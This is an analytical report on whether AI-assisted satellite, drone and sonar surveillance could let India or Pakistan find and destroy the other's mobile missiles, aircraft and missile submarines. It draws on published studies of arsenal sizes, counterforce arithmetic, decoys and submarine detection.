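# Does AI-enabled surveillance threaten the survivability of Indian and Pakistani nuclear forces?

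## How India and Pakistan protect their nuclear weapons, and what AI adds to surveillance

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and each now has fewer than 200 warheads. Each government wants the other to believe that enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack for it to strike back. Strategists call this retaliation a second strike. Survivability is the likelihood that enough weapons outlast a first attack to carry out a second strike. A counterforce attack targets an opponent's nuclear weapons rather than its cities.

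South Asian Voices' *The New Era of Counterforce in South Asia* recounts that early missiles and bombers were too inaccurate to aim at much besides cities. In a 1962 speech, US defense secretary Robert McNamara proposed aiming only at military installations. Such counterforce targeting is still difficult because one surviving warhead could wreck the centre of a city, so an attacker who hopes to escape retaliation has to destroy nearly all of the enemy's warheads. How many surviving warheads are enough to deter an attack is a political judgement about what the attacker would be willing to lose.

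The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), by the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, describes three ways to protect an arsenal. A country can harden its weapons in silos and bunkers, hide them and move them around, or build so many that some must survive. Hardening has lost much of its value against the best-equipped attackers. By Lieber and Press's figures, a warhead from a US submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 per cent chance today. India and Pakistan have small arsenals, so both depend mainly on concealment. That protection would weaken if satellites, drones and undersea sensors, with AI to sort and combine their data, could find enough of the hidden weapons to make a disarming strike look possible.

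### The two arsenals

Outsiders have to estimate the size of both arsenals. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that India had about 190 warheads in January 2026 and Pakistan had about 170.

| Estimated warheads, January 2026 | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| For aircraft | 48 | 36 |
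| For land-based missiles | 104 | 126 |
| For sea-based missiles | 12 | 0 |
| Others in storage, probably for additional or forthcoming missiles | 26 | 8 |
| Total | 190 | 170 |

*India's nuclear arsenal estimated at 190 warheads* (Telangana Today, 2026) reports that the Federation of American Scientists, a US research organisation, also estimates that India has 190 warheads, including 30 for missiles still in production. The match is only weak confirmation of SIPRI's estimate, because Kristensen and Korda lead the federation's nuclear research and use the same work for SIPRI.

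The estimate for Pakistan is even less certain. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*, calculate that Pakistan has enough plutonium and enriched uranium, in theory, for 308 to 569 warheads. They estimate that it has about 170, after allowing for the number of launchers, the rate of production and the material that Pakistan probably holds in reserve. This uncertainty helps the defender, because an attacker who does not know how many warheads exist cannot know how many are left after a strike.

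The estimate of 12 Indian warheads at sea is new. Kristensen and Korda think India may have begun to put a small number of warheads on a single missile submarine (a nuclear-powered submarine that carries nuclear ballistic missiles) for occasional patrols, but they are considerably uncertain about this. India's government has not acknowledged any such deployment, as IMPRI notes in *India’s Reported Deployment of 12 Nuclear Warheads*, and CAPSS (2026), an Indian think tank on air power, urged caution about the estimate. India does have missile submarines, and it commissioned its third in April 2026, according to Indian media reports cited in the Arms Control Association's *India Commissions Third Ballistic Missile Submarine* (2026).

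### Storage, movement and tunnels

Pakistan stores its warheads away from the missiles and aircraft that would deliver them. Samar Mubarik Mund, a former director of the complex that builds the missiles, said in 2013 that each weapon is kept in "three to four different parts at three to four different locations", and that technicians would assemble it only when a launch was near. But in 2024 Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who advises the country's nuclear command, spoke of an "operationally ready nuclear capability". Both descriptions can be accurate only if assembly is quick or practice has changed since 2013.

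Pakistan's land-based missiles sit on mobile launchers, heavy trucks that carry, raise and fire them. Kristensen and colleagues used satellite images to identify at least six bases, and possibly eight or nine, that may house nuclear-capable missiles. Four or five of these are along the Indian border and have shorter-range missiles, while the rest are further inland. Pakistan also appears to be strengthening bunkers and adding tunnels at the Sargodha weapons storage complex. In a crisis, its aircraft could disperse to airfields near underground stores and collect their bombs there.

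India, too, has long stored its warheads apart from its launchers, but that practice may be loosening. India now places some missiles in canisters, sealed tubes that make it easier to keep a missile ready with its warhead attached. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) judged that India seemed to be "pre-mating" some warheads. India also appears to use tunnels. Satellite images show a fortified underground complex near Morki that analysts think may store strategic weapons.

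Storing warheads separately from launchers guards against theft and unauthorised launch, but it leaves the forces most vulnerable before they disperse. While launchers are in garrison garages and warheads are in bunkers, an attacker needs only their fixed locations, some of which outside researchers have identified from commercial images. Once crews have fitted the warheads to missiles and driven them out, the attacker has to search for them. In the armed conflict of May 2025, India used conventional weapons to strike Pakistani air and missile bases that Kristensen and Korda assess as having nuclear missions.

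### Declared policies and the Chinese arsenal

Since 1999, India has had a no-first-use policy, under which it would use nuclear weapons only in retaliation. A 2003 caveat, which India reaffirmed in 2018, also allows nuclear retaliation for an attack with other weapons of mass destruction. SIPRI noted in an earlier yearbook that debate about the commitment has grown since 2018. If India adheres to this policy, its nuclear forces must be able to survive a nuclear attack and still retaliate.

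"Pakistan does not have a No First Use policy," Kidwai said in May 2024. Its doctrine of full spectrum deterrence calls for weapons of every range up to 2,750 kilometres, to deter conventional invasion as well as nuclear attack. Pakistan's weapons therefore have to survive long enough in a conventional war to keep the threat of first use believable. Kidwai has also claimed that with these ranges "there is no place for India's strategic weapons to hide", but a missile that can reach any point in India is of little use against a launcher whose position is unknown.

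India must also protect its nuclear forces from China, which had about 620 warheads in January 2026, more than three times India's number. India's newer long-range missiles appear to be meant chiefly for China. Like India, China declares a no-first-use policy, but India needs a survivable force in case China does not keep to it. India must therefore hide its weapons from a country that is richer and better equipped to find them than Pakistan is. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, finds that AI already enhances Chinese surveillance and reconnaissance. Pakistan has to treat anything India adds because of China as a possible threat to itself.

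### From finding a launcher to destroying it

In a 2019 brief for the Belfer Center, Christopher Clary and Vipin Narang, political scientists who study South Asia, described India's growing capabilities to "find, fix, and kill" Pakistani strategic weapons. This involves at least five tasks, and AI helps with some of them far more than with others.

An attacker must first find the weapon, which requires a sensor with a view of it. Ordinary camera satellites need daylight and clear skies, but satellites with synthetic aperture radar can also make images at night and through cloud. Drones can stay over one area for longer, but air defences may shoot them down. All of these produce more images than analysts can study, and AI is strongest at sorting through them. A program trained on labelled pictures of launchers can mark likely launchers in new images. Another can compare pictures of a garrison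 taken a week apart and flag changes such as an open garage, a new tunnel entrance or a missing truck. These programs cannot find a launcher that no sensor has captured, including one hidden under a mountain.

Identifying nuclear launchers is difficult. If a program wrongly marks one ordinary lorry in a hundred as a launcher, it will raise 1,000 false alarms after examining 100,000 lorries, while Kristensen and Korda estimate that Pakistan has 126 land-based launchers. Data fusion, which combines reports from different sensors into one estimate of what a target is and where it is, can reduce the number of false alarms. For example, a lorry-shaped object is more likely to be a launcher if it travels with guard vehicles and a receiver has picked up military radio traffic nearby. But Pakistan's launchers all appear to be dual-capable, meaning they can carry either a conventional or a nuclear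 warhead, so even a perfect image of a launcher would not show which it was carrying. Kristensen and colleagues have the same difficulty with whole bases, and say the greatest challenge of their work is the lack of reliable data for checking their images.

The attacker must then keep track of the launcher, and the main limit is revisit time, the interval between a satellite or group of satellites' successive looks at the same place. A launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within a circle of about 1,250 square kilometres half an hour after the last look, and about 5,000 square kilometres after an hour. The area grows with the square of the elapsed time (A = πv²t², for speed v and time t), though roads and terrain limit the launcher to part of that circle. Moving-target radar, which distinguishes moving vehicles from the ground behind them, helps only while the launcher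 is moving and the radar covers it.

AI can narrow the search for a mobile unit by learning its routines, such as the roads it prefers or the time it usually spends at one site, and ranking its most likely hiding places. It can also use a faint detection by one sensor to direct another to the spot. But a predicted location still has to be confirmed, and most of the data from which such a program could learn comes from peacetime exercises. Crews who expect an attack have strong reason to behave differently.

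After locating a launcher, the attacker has to hit it before it moves. Software can shorten the time it takes to get coordinates from an image, but not the missile's flight time or the time leaders take to authorise an attack on another country's nuclear forces. Attackers have more time against some targets. For example, Pakistan's oldest medium-range missile, the Ghauri, uses liquid fuel, which its crew has to load before launch.

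Finally, the attacker has to check whether the strike destroyed its targets. AI can quickly compare images from before and after the strike, but a satellite or drone has to return first and the smoke has to clear. A burnt-out decoy may look much like a burnt-out launcher, and an attacker who cannot tell them apart does not know whether to strike again or to expect retaliation.

An attacker must find, identify, track and strike each launcher, and small chances of failure at each step add up. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the attacker destroys 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, of the launchers, and about 43 of Pakistan's 126 would escape. With 99 per cent success at every step, about five would still escape. These percentages are only illustrations, and the calculation assumes that each success is independent of the others. It would not hold if the attacker broke a code that revealed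 every hiding place at once, or caught all the launchers in their garages.

The same chain applies to a missile submarine, with sonar and other undersea sensors doing most of the work of the cameras and radars.

### What the two militaries are known to do with AI

India set up a Defence AI Council under its defence minister in 2019, along with an agency to carry out projects. Sahar Khan, an independent analyst of South Asian security, describes the results in *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, a 2026 commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network. Khan writes that India's conventional forces now use automated air-defence networks and AI-assisted intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, among other systems. Saalman adds details from technical, media and industry reports: an AI accelerator from the French firm Thales for imagery and reconnaissance on India's Rafale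 fighters, a range of drones, and work on uncrewed underwater vehicles for surveillance, decoy and strike.

Pakistan's air force has opened AI research centres. In February 2026 it completed the Golden Eagle exercise, practising AI-enabled operations that linked crewed aircraft with strike drones. Khan writes that Pakistan's army is investing in AI-enabled surveillance, mainly to offset India's lead. This is evidence of spending and intent, but not of how well any system works.

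It is still an assumption that these programmes extend to hunting for nuclear weapons. In official releases, India presents its AI-enabled uncrewed systems as tools for border security, disaster relief and conventional warfare, including anti-submarine warfare. Saalman judges that India's AI weapons work is not strongly nuclear-related, though it could have nuclear uses later. Khan writes that AI-enhanced surveillance offers better tracking of mobile assets, but names no Indian or Pakistani system that has tracked a nuclear launcher. Secrecy may partly explain the lack of public evidence. AI that analyses satellite images of an opponent's garrisons need not be connected to a country's own nuclear command, where Kristensen and Korda report a general assumption that AI mainly does support work such as maintenance and training.

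### Three views of the danger

Lieber and Press argue in their Belfer Center brief that concealment is failing as better sensors and faster data processing erode the protection that mobility once gave, especially for weaker countries with small arsenals.

In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, MacDonald concludes that enough mobile missiles would survive. MacDonald estimates that tracking them from space would take 50 or more radar satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and cheap countermeasures could still defeat the system.

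Khan writes in the APLN commentary that AI "only has to change perceptions of survivability" for leaders in a crisis to feel pressure to act first, whether or not a disarming strike would work.

Clary and Narang (2019) argue in *India's Counterforce Temptations* that India is deliberately seeking more flexible nuclear options. In a policy brief drawn from that article, they report dramatic growth in India's precise weapons and in its means of finding Pakistani nuclear systems. They also judge that India is far from able to carry out a counterforce strike on Pakistan, and that merely pursuing that ability creates dangerous incentives to strike first. Their assessment of India's capability dates from 2019, and sensors and software have improved a good deal since then.

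## Could mobile missiles on land be found and destroyed?

Whether India could disarm Pakistan depends largely on whether it could keep track of the trucks that carry Pakistan's missiles. The most detailed public model of such a search covers North Korea. It appears in *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017), the journal article on which their Belfer Center brief is based.

### The North Korean model

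The scenario is a US-led attack on a small force of mobile launchers, which stay in hardened shelters in peacetime and partly disperse when war begins. Radar satellites search large areas for them. Civilian radar satellites can already scan a strip about 150 kilometres wide and detect truck-sized vehicles moving within it. A strip centred on a garrison covers every road a launcher could reach in two hours at about 40 kilometres an hour.

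Lieber and Press mapped the country's roads, worked out which of them a satellite could see past the mountains, and counted how often satellites would pass close enough to see them. On average, a satellite could see 90 per cent of the roads and would make about two and a half useful passes a day. If the United States and its allies pooled their 20 military and intelligence radar satellites, one could pass over as often as every 24 minutes.

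Drones would watch the roads between satellite passes. Four drones circling 80 kilometres outside North Korea's border could see 54 per cent of the roads. Four stealthy drones inside the country could check 84 per cent of them, if each had five minutes to fly towards a suspicious vehicle. Together the two groups would cover 97 per cent. Keeping four drones on station around the clock takes at least 12 aircraft, even without losses.

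These figures measure how much road a sensor could see. The chance of destroying a launcher is lower, because the launcher also has to be on the road and recognisable when the sensor looks. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, warned that readers could overestimate how vulnerable launchers are, since Lieber and Press concede only in a footnote that the results do not apply directly to much larger countries.

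Pakistan is more than six times the size of North Korea, and India has far fewer than 20 radar satellites of its own. The flat terrain on much of the Pakistani side of the border does help India, because radar on an aircraft inside India would have fewer mountains in its way. Several of Pakistan's missile bases are also near that border.

### What India can see

Clary and Narang compared India's surveillance of Pakistan in 2003 and 2018. In 2003 India's best camera satellite had a resolution of about 6 metres, enough to show an aircraft hangar but virtually useless for finding vehicles. By 2018 its best had a resolution of 0.65 metres, at which an analyst can tell one type of missile from another. India had no radar satellites in 2003 but two by 2018, and these could show whether a launcher was at a known site.

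India's drones improved even more. In 2003 its longest-range drone could fly 300 kilometres. By 2018 India had Israeli-made Herons with a range of 1,000 kilometres, which could circle over almost any part of Pakistan. With moving-target radar, a single Heron above a storage complex could detect a truck leaving, take a detailed image of it as it moved, and follow it. India would then not need to search a whole province for that launcher. Pakistan could protect the complex with anti-aircraft missiles, but their arrival in an otherwise empty district would suggest that something valuable was there.

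To do this, the drone has to be over Pakistan when the launchers leave. Clary and Narang thought that a Heron was vulnerable only to fighters and a few Chinese-made missile systems, but those are enough to make a long patrol risky. In the fighting of May 2025, each side reported shooting down many of the other's drones.

India now plans to have 52 surveillance satellites by 2029, at a cost of about 27,000 crore rupees, or roughly $3 billion. Launching them on time will be difficult. The PSLV, the rocket India normally uses for such satellites, failed in May 2025, destroying a radar satellite, and again on its next flight. It is due to fly again in early 2027. Pakistan, which relies on Chinese rockets, has meanwhile made six satellite launches in 16 months.

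Both countries can also buy commercial images. The American company Planet has 21 camera satellites that together photograph a given place about six times a day, according to Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*. But Fetter and Sankaran calculate that, because of darkness and cloud, camera satellites have a usable view of land only about 30 per cent of the time. An attacker who wants to follow launchers around the clock therefore needs radar.

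### Losing a launcher between two looks

Suppose a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour for 24 minutes, the best revisit time in the North Korean model. It could then be anywhere within 16 kilometres of where it was last seen, an area of about 800 square kilometres. If one Indian warhead would wreck any launcher within 2 kilometres, India would need more than 60 warheads, about a third of its estimated arsenal, to cover the whole area for a single launcher. It would need far fewer if it attacked only the roads and likely hiding places, and only one if the next satellite found the launcher again.

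The launcher's crew can make that second sighting unlikely. Satellites follow predictable orbits, and a proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* (2021) argues that launchers would move only in the gaps between passes and hide the rest of the time, when moving-target radar cannot detect them. High-resolution radar satellites can show parked vehicles, but only over a small area at once. After a few such moves, the attacker loses track of the launcher for as long as it can stay hidden. Lieber and Press reply that this takes precise knowledge of the orbits and leaves drivers little margin for error. Their objection is fair for a 24-minute gap, but Pakistani crews would have longer gaps.

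MacDonald based his estimate of 50 or more satellites and a few hundred billion dollars on simulations. He designed several groups of radar satellites and ran each scenario many times with random variations to see how often the satellites would detect launchers. He also modeled how the attacker's uncertainty about each launcher's position changed, and planned attacks that covered the possible positions with the blast areas of warheads. He simulated these attacks against two adversaries based on real nuclear forces, one as strong as the attacker and one weaker.

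India plans to launch 52 satellites, the same number that MacDonald considers, but the two fleets are very different. MacDonald's are all radar satellites for tracking launchers, and his estimate implies that each would cost several billion dollars. India's will cost roughly $60 million each, include cameras as well as radars, and also have to watch China and the Indian Ocean.

MacDonald's price may be out of date, however. Fetter and Sankaran report that the Finnish company ICEYE builds 85-kilogram radar satellites for $5–10 million each. In 2007, the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that each extra military radar satellite would cost about $1 billion. A small satellite can search only about a hundredth as much ground, so it would take about 100 of them, costing $500 million to $1 billion, to cover the same area as one large satellite. That is a modest saving at best, but 100 satellites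 pass over a target far more often than one does. Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites, far more than India plans, could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

If a defender defeated even a large radar system, satellites could no longer search wide areas at night and through cloud, because no other type can do this. The Stanton proposal names jammers and simple physical decoys as cheap ways to defeat the radar. In a later talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) argued that simple operating habits are enough to protect mobile missiles today, and that other scholars underestimate this protection because they implicitly assume that crews will operate their launchers badly.

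The attacker can also respond to countermeasures. Green, Long and colleagues (2017), writing about a US hunt for Chinese missiles, criticised analysts who consider the defender's latest move but not the attacker's response. For example, jamming shows the attacker which area to search, and sensors that measure many wavelengths of light may pick up small differences between a decoy and a real launcher. Crews also need fuel, rest and contact with their support vehicles, so staying hidden and silent gets harder as the days pass. That difficulty matters less in a short war, such as the four days of fighting in May 2025.

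Lieber and Press expect countries hunting for mobile missiles to do well against those hiding them, because the hunters are usually richer. India's economy is about ten times the size of Pakistan's, which gives India an advantage, but the systems in these American studies would strain even the US budget.

### False alarms and decoys

AI helps most with recognising launchers, but false alarms limit its value. The hypothetical detector described earlier wrongly flags 1 per cent of 100,000 ordinary trucks. If it also caught 95 per cent of 50 launchers, only about 48 of its 1,048 alarms would be correct, or fewer than 5 per cent.

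Data fusion could make the alarms much more reliable. If a second sensor with the same error rates checked every alarm, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, about 45 launchers and 10 ordinary trucks would remain. About 82 per cent of the remaining alarms would be right, but five launchers would be missed. Better AI could have a similar effect with one sensor if it cut the rate of false alarms by 99 per cent.

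Deception could undo most of that gain. Suppose Pakistan puts out 200 decoys, each as likely as a real launcher to pass both checks. About 180 would pass, and the share of alarms that were correct would fall to 19 per cent. Training the program further would help only if decoys and launchers differed in the images.

A defender can also disguise the real launchers. Fetter and Sankaran describe a 1980s Soviet programme to put an intercontinental missile in a vehicle that looked like a common lorry. Even with the sharpest satellite images, no one could have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of other lorries on Soviet roads. Generative AI could similarly produce large numbers of fake radio transmissions that sound authentic. Fetter and Sankaran add that a country may not practise all of these deceptions in peacetime.

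The hunt for Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War shows how badly an attacker can misjudge its results. The US-led coalition carried out nearly 1,500 air strikes against mobile Scud launchers, and its aircrews believed they had destroyed about 80. Clary and Narang conclude that the aircrews probably destroyed none. The crews had apparently hit decoys and other vehicles, such as fuel tankers.

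The coalition in the 1991 Gulf War had radar-equipped spy planes and many satellites, so Clary and Narang see no enormous gap between its sensors and India's in 2018. But the coalition had not identified Iraq's launch sites and hiding places before the war, while India has probably been looking for Pakistan's for decades. India might therefore do better, but its leaders would still have trouble knowing how well they had done.

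Sensors have improved greatly since 1991, but the recent Iran war suggests that dispersal still works. KEI's *Tactical and Operational Lessons North Korea Is Learning From the Iran War* describes how Iran spread out its mobile launchers and underground depots enough to keep US and Israeli aircraft from destroying them all. Those air forces had far better means of finding targets than India has. They did enormous damage, but a disarming strike has to destroy nearly every target.

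The May 2025 conflict tested the accuracy of strikes more than the ability to track moving targets. On the ground, India mostly hit fixed targets such as runways, hangars and radar sites. Some air-defence radars can move, but they reveal their position when they transmit. There is no public evidence that either country hunted the other's dispersed nuclear launchers. India showed that it can hit known locations, including bases with a nuclear role, which gives Pakistan more reason to move its launchers out early.

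### Tunnels, airfields and railways

Some of Pakistan's suspected underground sites appear large enough for dozens of launchers. Digging a tunnel is hard to hide from satellites, and an attacker who collapses the entrances may trap everything inside. Green and colleagues suggest that tunnels could therefore help the attacker. But Clary and Narang point out that the attacker cannot tell whether a tunnel holds dozens of launchers or none. Without knowing the layout, India might have to strike every entrance separately, so even an empty site could use up several warheads.

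Aircraft pose a similar problem. Pakistan's nuclear-capable aircraft normally fly from four airfields, but in a crisis they could spread out to many more. Clary and Narang calculated that India would need 89 warheads: two for each of the Pakistani air force's 11 main flying bases, one for each of 24 other long runways, and one for each of 43 shorter runways that Mirage 5 aircraft might be able to use. They put the need at nearly 100 once Pakistan is on alert, because its pilots also practise using motorways. Nearly 100 warheads is about half of India's estimated arsenal, and India needs some of its warheads to deter China. India could manage with fewer if it knew where nearly all the aircraft were and trusted its air defences to stop the rest.

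India is also making its missiles harder to find. In September 2025 it test-fired the Agni-Prime, which has a range of up to 2,000 kilometres, from a launcher on a train. India has nearly 70,000 kilometres of railway, and a missile train could hide in tunnels or pass for ordinary freight. It cannot leave the tracks, though, so an attacker could concentrate on junctions and sidings. Pakistan would have to search a country four times its own size with a handful of satellites. China is a more serious threat to these missiles. Fetter and Sankaran report that it launched more than 400 satellites in two years as it built up its military surveillance and targeting.

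### The odds of destroying every launcher

India would probably attack Pakistan's longer-range missiles first, because the short-range ones cannot easily reach major Indian cities. If Pakistan had 50 launchers for these longer-range missiles, and India had a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one independently, five would survive on average. The chance of destroying all 50 would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. India would need a 98.6 per cent success rate against each launcher to have an even chance of destroying them all. Clary and Narang likewise estimate that 90 per cent success would leave perhaps five missiles, normally enough to deter any reasonable Indian leader.

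The chance of destroying every launcher is higher if they are grouped together. If all 50 were still in five garrisons, and India had a 90 per cent chance of destroying each garrison and everything in it, the chance of destroying all 50 launchers would be 59 per cent.

A single failure could also cause India to miss every launcher. Suppose India relied entirely on one intercepted communications link, which had a 90 per cent chance of giving every launcher's position correctly and a 10 per cent chance of giving every one wrongly. The average number of survivors would still be five, but India would have a 90 per cent chance of destroying the entire force and a 10 per cent chance of facing all 50.

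Missile defence might stop some of the surviving missiles. If each remaining launcher fired one missile and India's interceptors stopped 80 per cent of them, each of the original 50 launchers would have a 2 per cent chance of landing a warhead. India would then have a 36 per cent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of escaping retaliation from these missiles, compared with 0.5 per cent without defences.

India's defence research agency has claimed a 99.8 per cent success rate for its two-layer missile defence system. At that rate, India would have about a 99 per cent chance of escaping a hit from Pakistan's surviving missiles. Clary and Narang did not believe the claim, and judged in 2019 that India's defences were nowhere near able to stop those missiles. They took India's purchase of the Russian S-400 air and missile defence system more seriously.

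In 2017 Pakistan tested the Ababeel, a missile designed to carry several warheads and so overwhelm Indian interceptors. But this also makes each launcher a more valuable target. If an Ababeel carried four warheads, India could destroy all four by finding and striking one truck.

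## Could missile submarines be found?

India has only three missile submarines, and usually no more than one would be on patrol, so an attacker would have just one to find at sea. But seawater blocks light and radar, so the satellites and drones used to find trucks cannot detect a submarine once it has dived.

### India's submarines and their missiles

| Submarine | Entered service | Launch tubes | Possible load |
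|---|---|---|---|
| Arihant | 2016 | 4 | 12 K-15 |
| Arighat | 2024 | 4 | 12 K-15 or 4 K-4 |
| Aridhaman | April 2026 | 8 | 24 K-15 or 8 K-4 |
| Fourth boat | expected 2027 | 8 | similar to Aridhaman |

The K-15 has a range of about 750 kilometres and the K-4 about 3,500. India had tested the K-4 several times but had not yet deployed it as of April 2026, according to Peri's *The Coming of Age of India's Nuclear Triad* (2026). Kristensen and Korda expect the K-4 to enter service in 2027.

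A missile's range determines where its submarine can hide. To hit Karachi with a K-15, a boat has to be in the Arabian Sea, within reach of Pakistan's ships and aircraft. Islamabad is more than 1,000 kilometres inland, beyond the range of any K-15 fired from the sea. The safest place for an Indian boat is probably the Bay of Bengal, on the far side of India from Pakistan, but a K-15 fired from there could not reach Pakistan or any major Chinese city.

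With the K-4, a boat could hit Pakistan from almost anywhere in the bay, an area of about 2 million square kilometres. China is harder to reach. Singh (2026) calculates in *Practice Makes Deterrence* that Beijing is about 3,200 kilometres from the northernmost part of the bay, so a boat that had to threaten Beijing would have to stay in the north. It would have roughly 200,000 square kilometres to hide in, a tenth of the bay. India is developing missiles with ranges above 5,000 kilometres, and a larger class of submarine for the mid-2030s, which would remove this restriction.

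### How many warheads are at sea?

Peri writes that India needs at least three missile submarines (SSBNs) to keep one at sea all the time, because the other two will be in maintenance or in transit. But The Strategist's *With its third SSBN, India edges closer to continuous at-sea deterrence* points out that a single long repair could leave a three-boat fleet with nothing on patrol. Britain and France each keep four boats for this reason. Arihant's limited endurance makes India's schedule even tighter. India can probably now keep a boat at sea most of the time, but not always.

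It is less clear whether that boat carries nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda tentatively place 12 warheads on occasional patrols, which matches the number of K-15 missiles Arihant can carry. Some news reports were less cautious. StratNews Global's *India’s Deployment Of A Nuclear Deterrent At Sea Catches The World’s Attention*, for example, put the warheads "almost certainly" aboard a submarine on patrol.

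Abdul Moiz Khan (2026), of the Center for International Strategic Studies in Islamabad, calculates that the three boats could carry up to 48 K-15s in total, four times the number of warheads that Kristensen and Korda think India has for these boats.

If India keeps the warheads ashore until a crisis, the submarines add little to survivability, because an attacker could destroy submarines and warheads together in port. Singh adds that loading the warheads during a crisis would be difficult and might provoke the attack India feared. Singh therefore wants India to arm its submarines on peacetime patrols, which would require civilian leaders to trust a crew with complete nuclear weapons far from shore.

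### Pakistan's cruise missile

Pakistan has no nuclear-powered submarines but plans to put a nuclear-capable cruise missile, the Babur-3, on conventional ones. It tested the missile in 2017, but Kristensen and Korda do not count it as deployed and expect it to enter service in 2027. Pakistan could put the missile on its French-designed Agosta boats or on the eight Chinese-designed Hangor-class boats it is acquiring.

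The Babur-3 has a range of only 450 kilometres. Mumbai is nearly 900 kilometres from Karachi, so a submarine would have to travel about halfway there before it could fire at the city. India's navy and aircraft can search those waters from nearby bases. Delhi is out of range because it is more than 800 kilometres from the sea. A conventional submarine is very quiet on its batteries, but it has to come up regularly to recharge them with its diesel engines. Some submarines have a second engine that needs no outside air, which lets them stay down for longer at low speed.

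These boats would be most exposed at the start of a crisis. In port they are fixed targets that any camera satellite can photograph, and India could destroy them with conventional missiles. Rej (2023) argues in *Pakistan's sea-based nuclear deterrent and its asymmetric escalation strategy* that if Pakistan sent them to sea to save them, the Indian navy would probably sink them. Rej notes that India could not tell which boats carried nuclear missiles, so it would have reason to hunt them all. Rej first presented this argument in 2018 and did not estimate how long the hunt would take. The Hangor boats should make the hunt harder.

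*India-Pakistan Deterrence Is Not About Counting Submarines* (Fornasiero, 2026) argues that the Babur-3 still helps Pakistan by giving India one more place to search. For now, though, the survival of Pakistan's arsenal depends on its trucks and aircraft.

### How navies find submarines

The main method of finding submarines is passive sonar, or listening for their machinery and propellers. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains that passive sonar usually gives only the direction of the sound, so the hunter has to manoeuvre to work out the distance. Detection ranges can be very short, as when a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

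Active sonar sends out pulses of sound and detects the echoes. It can find a silent boat, but the boat's crew can usually detect the pulses from much further away than the sonar can detect the boat, so they have time to turn away.

A submarine leaves other traces. Its steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but only enough to measure at close range. Its wake can disturb the surface, and radar satellites can sometimes detect this. Stefanick found no evidence that they can do so reliably when a missile submarine is deep and moving slowly, as it normally is on patrol.

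Navies also lay long lines of underwater microphones on the seabed, which work best across a strait or outside a port. Uncrewed underwater vehicles could carry sensors into places too dangerous for a crewed submarine, but their batteries limit their speed and endurance, so they would have to follow a submarine in relays. Stefanick calculates that if each vehicle could signal to the next over 10 kilometres, covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 vehicles. At the same spacing, covering the Bay of Bengal would take about 20,000.

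Warm, shallow seas make submarines harder to hear. Sound bends downwards from the warm surface and loses strength each time it bounces off the seabed. In the northern Bay of Bengal, fresh water from the Ganges and Brahmaputra also affects how sound travels, and the effect changes with the seasons, so a sonar that works well in one month may do badly in another.

### What machine learning adds

A sonar program may have to check thousands or even millions of stretches of noise an hour for a submarine. If it checked a million an hour and raised a false alarm only once in 100,000 checks, it would still report 240 false submarines a day, in a sea with perhaps one real one. The operators could make it less sensitive, but it would then miss the faintest signals, which are the ones a quiet submarine makes.

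Machine learning can improve this trade-off by learning the combination of tones that a particular boat's pumps, engine and propeller produce. Stefanick reports that neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, can outperform older methods on some sonar tasks given enough training data. They work best when combined with models of how sound travels through the ocean. But they still perform worse as the signal gets fainter against the background, and Stefanick found no comprehensive study of how well they cope with changes in noise and sound transmission.

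A high score on clear recordings is therefore weak evidence that a program could find a quiet submarine in the open sea. A rival navy would also need recordings of India's missile submarines. India has only three, and the rival would have to record each one at several speeds and in different seasons while its crew tried to stay quiet.

AI can also help with data fusion, which combines data from several sensors. Normally each sensor processes its own data and sends a short report of anything it detects. If a computer combines the raw data first, signals too weak to count individually may together reveal a moving boat. This works better than separate detection in noisy water, but it requires sending far more data, and radio barely penetrates the sea. The sensors therefore need cables, or vehicles that surface and risk discovery.

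A tracking program links successive contacts into a path, and with enough false contacts it will build convincing paths for submarines that do not exist. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that, above a certain density of false contacts, such programs can fail even with unlimited computing power. Tracking would then require better sensors or more of them.

### Will the oceans become transparent?

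The best-known forecast that submarines will no longer be able to hide is *Transparent Oceans?*, from the Australian National University. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues assessed the likely progress of whole fields of science up to the 2050s, with software that intelligence analysts use to combine uncertain evidence into probabilities. They concluded that the oceans are at least likely, and from some perspectives very likely, to become transparent by then. Better concealment would only lower the probability of detection from "very likely" to "likely".

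The argument that missile submarines could be found does not depend on any single invention. Western navies made their submarines far quieter during the Cold War, but quieter machinery does not remove a submarine's other traces. ANU Reporter's *Progress in detection tech could render submarines useless by the 2050s* explains that a submarine changes the physical, chemical and biological properties of the water it passes through, and that a nuclear-powered one emits radiation. If sensors for all of these traces improve together, AI could combine many faint signs of the same boat.

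This is a structured judgement about future science, and no one has yet shown that such a system works at sea. *Prospects for game-changers in submarine-detection technology*, in The Strategist, describes similar fears in the 1970s and 1980s, but submarines stayed hidden. The Guardian reports many recent claims, mostly from China, about quantum sensors, satellite tracking and real-time AI processing, but says much of this is speculative.

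Stefanick gives the most detailed reply, and expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike weapons for at least 20 years. Stefanick argues that new sensors will help the defender sooner than the attacker, because they are easier to install and maintain near home, where a navy can use them to catch enemy submarines that come looking for its own. A navy can also make a cheap decoy by playing a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Generative AI could produce more varied recordings, which Stefanick expects to be an improvement but not a revolutionary one.

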